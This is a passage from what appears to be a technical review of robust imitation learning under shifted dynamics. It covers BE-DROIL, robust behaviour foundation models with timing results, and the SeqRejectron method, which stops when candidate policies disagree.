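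The comparison with cloning does not isolate the effect of the weights. BE-DROIL's policy sampled actions from a Gaussian distribution during training and used a different activation function, learning rate, batch size and number of training steps than cloning did. Running BE-DROIL with every weight fixed at 1 would show how much the adversary contributes. This control is particularly important because the adversary should have almost no power in these simulators.

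### The expert's policy and the learner's mistakes

BE-DROIL assumes that the expert would follow the same policy under the new dynamics. A driver should brake earlier on ice, for example, but the method would treat the dry-road policy as correct there too. At best, it can only do as well as the old policy does in the new environment. The baselines did not include the expert's policy in the altered simulators, which would have shown how close the learners came to this limit.

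The adversary also changes where the expert goes, not where the learner goes, so the objective leaves out the states the learner reaches when its own errors take it off course. By contrast, *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction*, which supplied BE-DROIL's smoothed distance, reweights cloning to protect against covariate shift but assumes that the dynamics stay the same.

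*Distributionally Robust and Safe Imitation Learning* (Aboudonia and Hovakimyan, 2026) addresses both problems together. It uses Taylor Series Imitation Learning, which *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning* (2025) describes as penalising errors that grow when the policy acts. A separate adaptive controller handles uncertainty about the dynamics. The paper demonstrates the combination on a drone that has to avoid unsafe regions.

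### Robust behaviour foundation models

BE-DROIL trains a new policy for every task. In a 2026 summary of his doctoral work, Agrawal planned to extend it to behaviour foundation models, which learn many behaviours in advance from a large exploratory dataset. Such a model contains a family of policies, each selected by a short list of numbers, z. To imitate an expert, the user searches for the z whose policy best matches a few demonstrations. Agrawal expected the extension to be difficult because the worst dynamics may differ for each policy.

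*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) avoids this difficulty by leaving the pretrained model unchanged and making only the search for z robust. RBFM-Light, like DRBC, uses an adversary that can reweight states freely. RBFM-Heavy adds BE-DROIL's flow constraint and weights. Both methods need a million exploratory transitions from the original environment, which the strictly batch setting does not allow.

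They tested the methods on 12 tasks with three simulated robots, using four expert trajectories per task. RBFM-Heavy usually held up best as the dynamics changed, followed by RBFM-Light and then the ordinary search. When the limit on a four-legged robot's motor commands passed a certain point, the performance of all three methods collapsed.

They also compared the methods with BE-DROIL and DRBC on a two-legged walker whose body mass increased by up to 100 percent. Both new methods outperformed the older ones throughout. BE-DROIL did much worse than the ordinary foundation model under small and moderate changes but matched or slightly beat it under large ones. The comparison may have favoured the foundation models, because the expert demonstrations also came from a pretrained behaviour foundation model.

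The time needed to learn one task differed greatly:

| Method | Time per task |
|---|---|
| DRBC | 5 h 23 min |
| BE-DROIL | 6 h 10 min |
| Ordinary foundation model | 1 min |
| RBFM-Light | 5 min |
| RBFM-Heavy | 10 min |

The foundation model figures exclude about 14 hours of pretraining, so RBFM-Heavy saves time over BE-DROIL only from the third task onward on the same robot. RBFM-Heavy also depends on good pretraining. With only 100,000 exploratory transitions instead of a million, none of the three search methods was clearly better.

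RBFM-Heavy did better than RBFM-Light, which fits the claim that the flow constraint helps. But both used a limit of 0.8, and without the flow constraint, a limit that high puts about 80 percent of the weight on the worst error in each batch. RBFM-Light may therefore have done worse because it was too cautious. In a separate test of RBFM-Heavy, lowering the limit raised scores under the original dynamics but made them fall more sharply when the ground became softer.

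### Information from the new environment

Other methods reduce the uncertainty with additional data. *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) uses demonstrations from experts in several environments and lets the learner practise. *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that trains in an imperfect simulator. It cannot practise in the real environment, but it has recordings of the states the expert visits there.

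Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), in *Learning When to Stop*, let the learner stop when it cannot determine what the expert would do. The learner has recordings of the expert's states and actions in the old environment, but only of the same expert's states in the new one. They point out that if the expert visits entirely different states in the two environments, even unlimited data from the old one is not enough to determine the right actions in the new one.

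For experts who always take the same action in a given state, their algorithm, SeqRejectron, works as follows:

1. Find the candidate policies that agree with every recorded action, and choose one to follow.
2. Use the state recordings from the new environment to select a small group of other candidates as checks.
3. Follow the chosen policy until one of the checks would take a different action, then stop.

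Suppose the expert on the three-cell track starts in cell 2 and always commands right, so the original recordings never include cell 1. After training, the floor tilts and the robot sometimes slides back into cell 1. A policy that commands left there fits the old recordings as well as one that commands right. If the learner chose one of these policies and uses the other as a check, the robot stops when it reaches cell 1. BE-DROIL would have to choose a command, with no basis in its recordings for preferring left or right.

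Goel and colleagues prove that, with enough recordings, the learner rarely stops in the old environment and, in the new one, does almost as well as the expert until it stops. The number of recordings required does not grow with the length of the task if the set of candidate policies and the limit on an episode's total cost are fixed. The guarantee holds for any change in the dynamics, but it does not ensure that the learner will finish the task.
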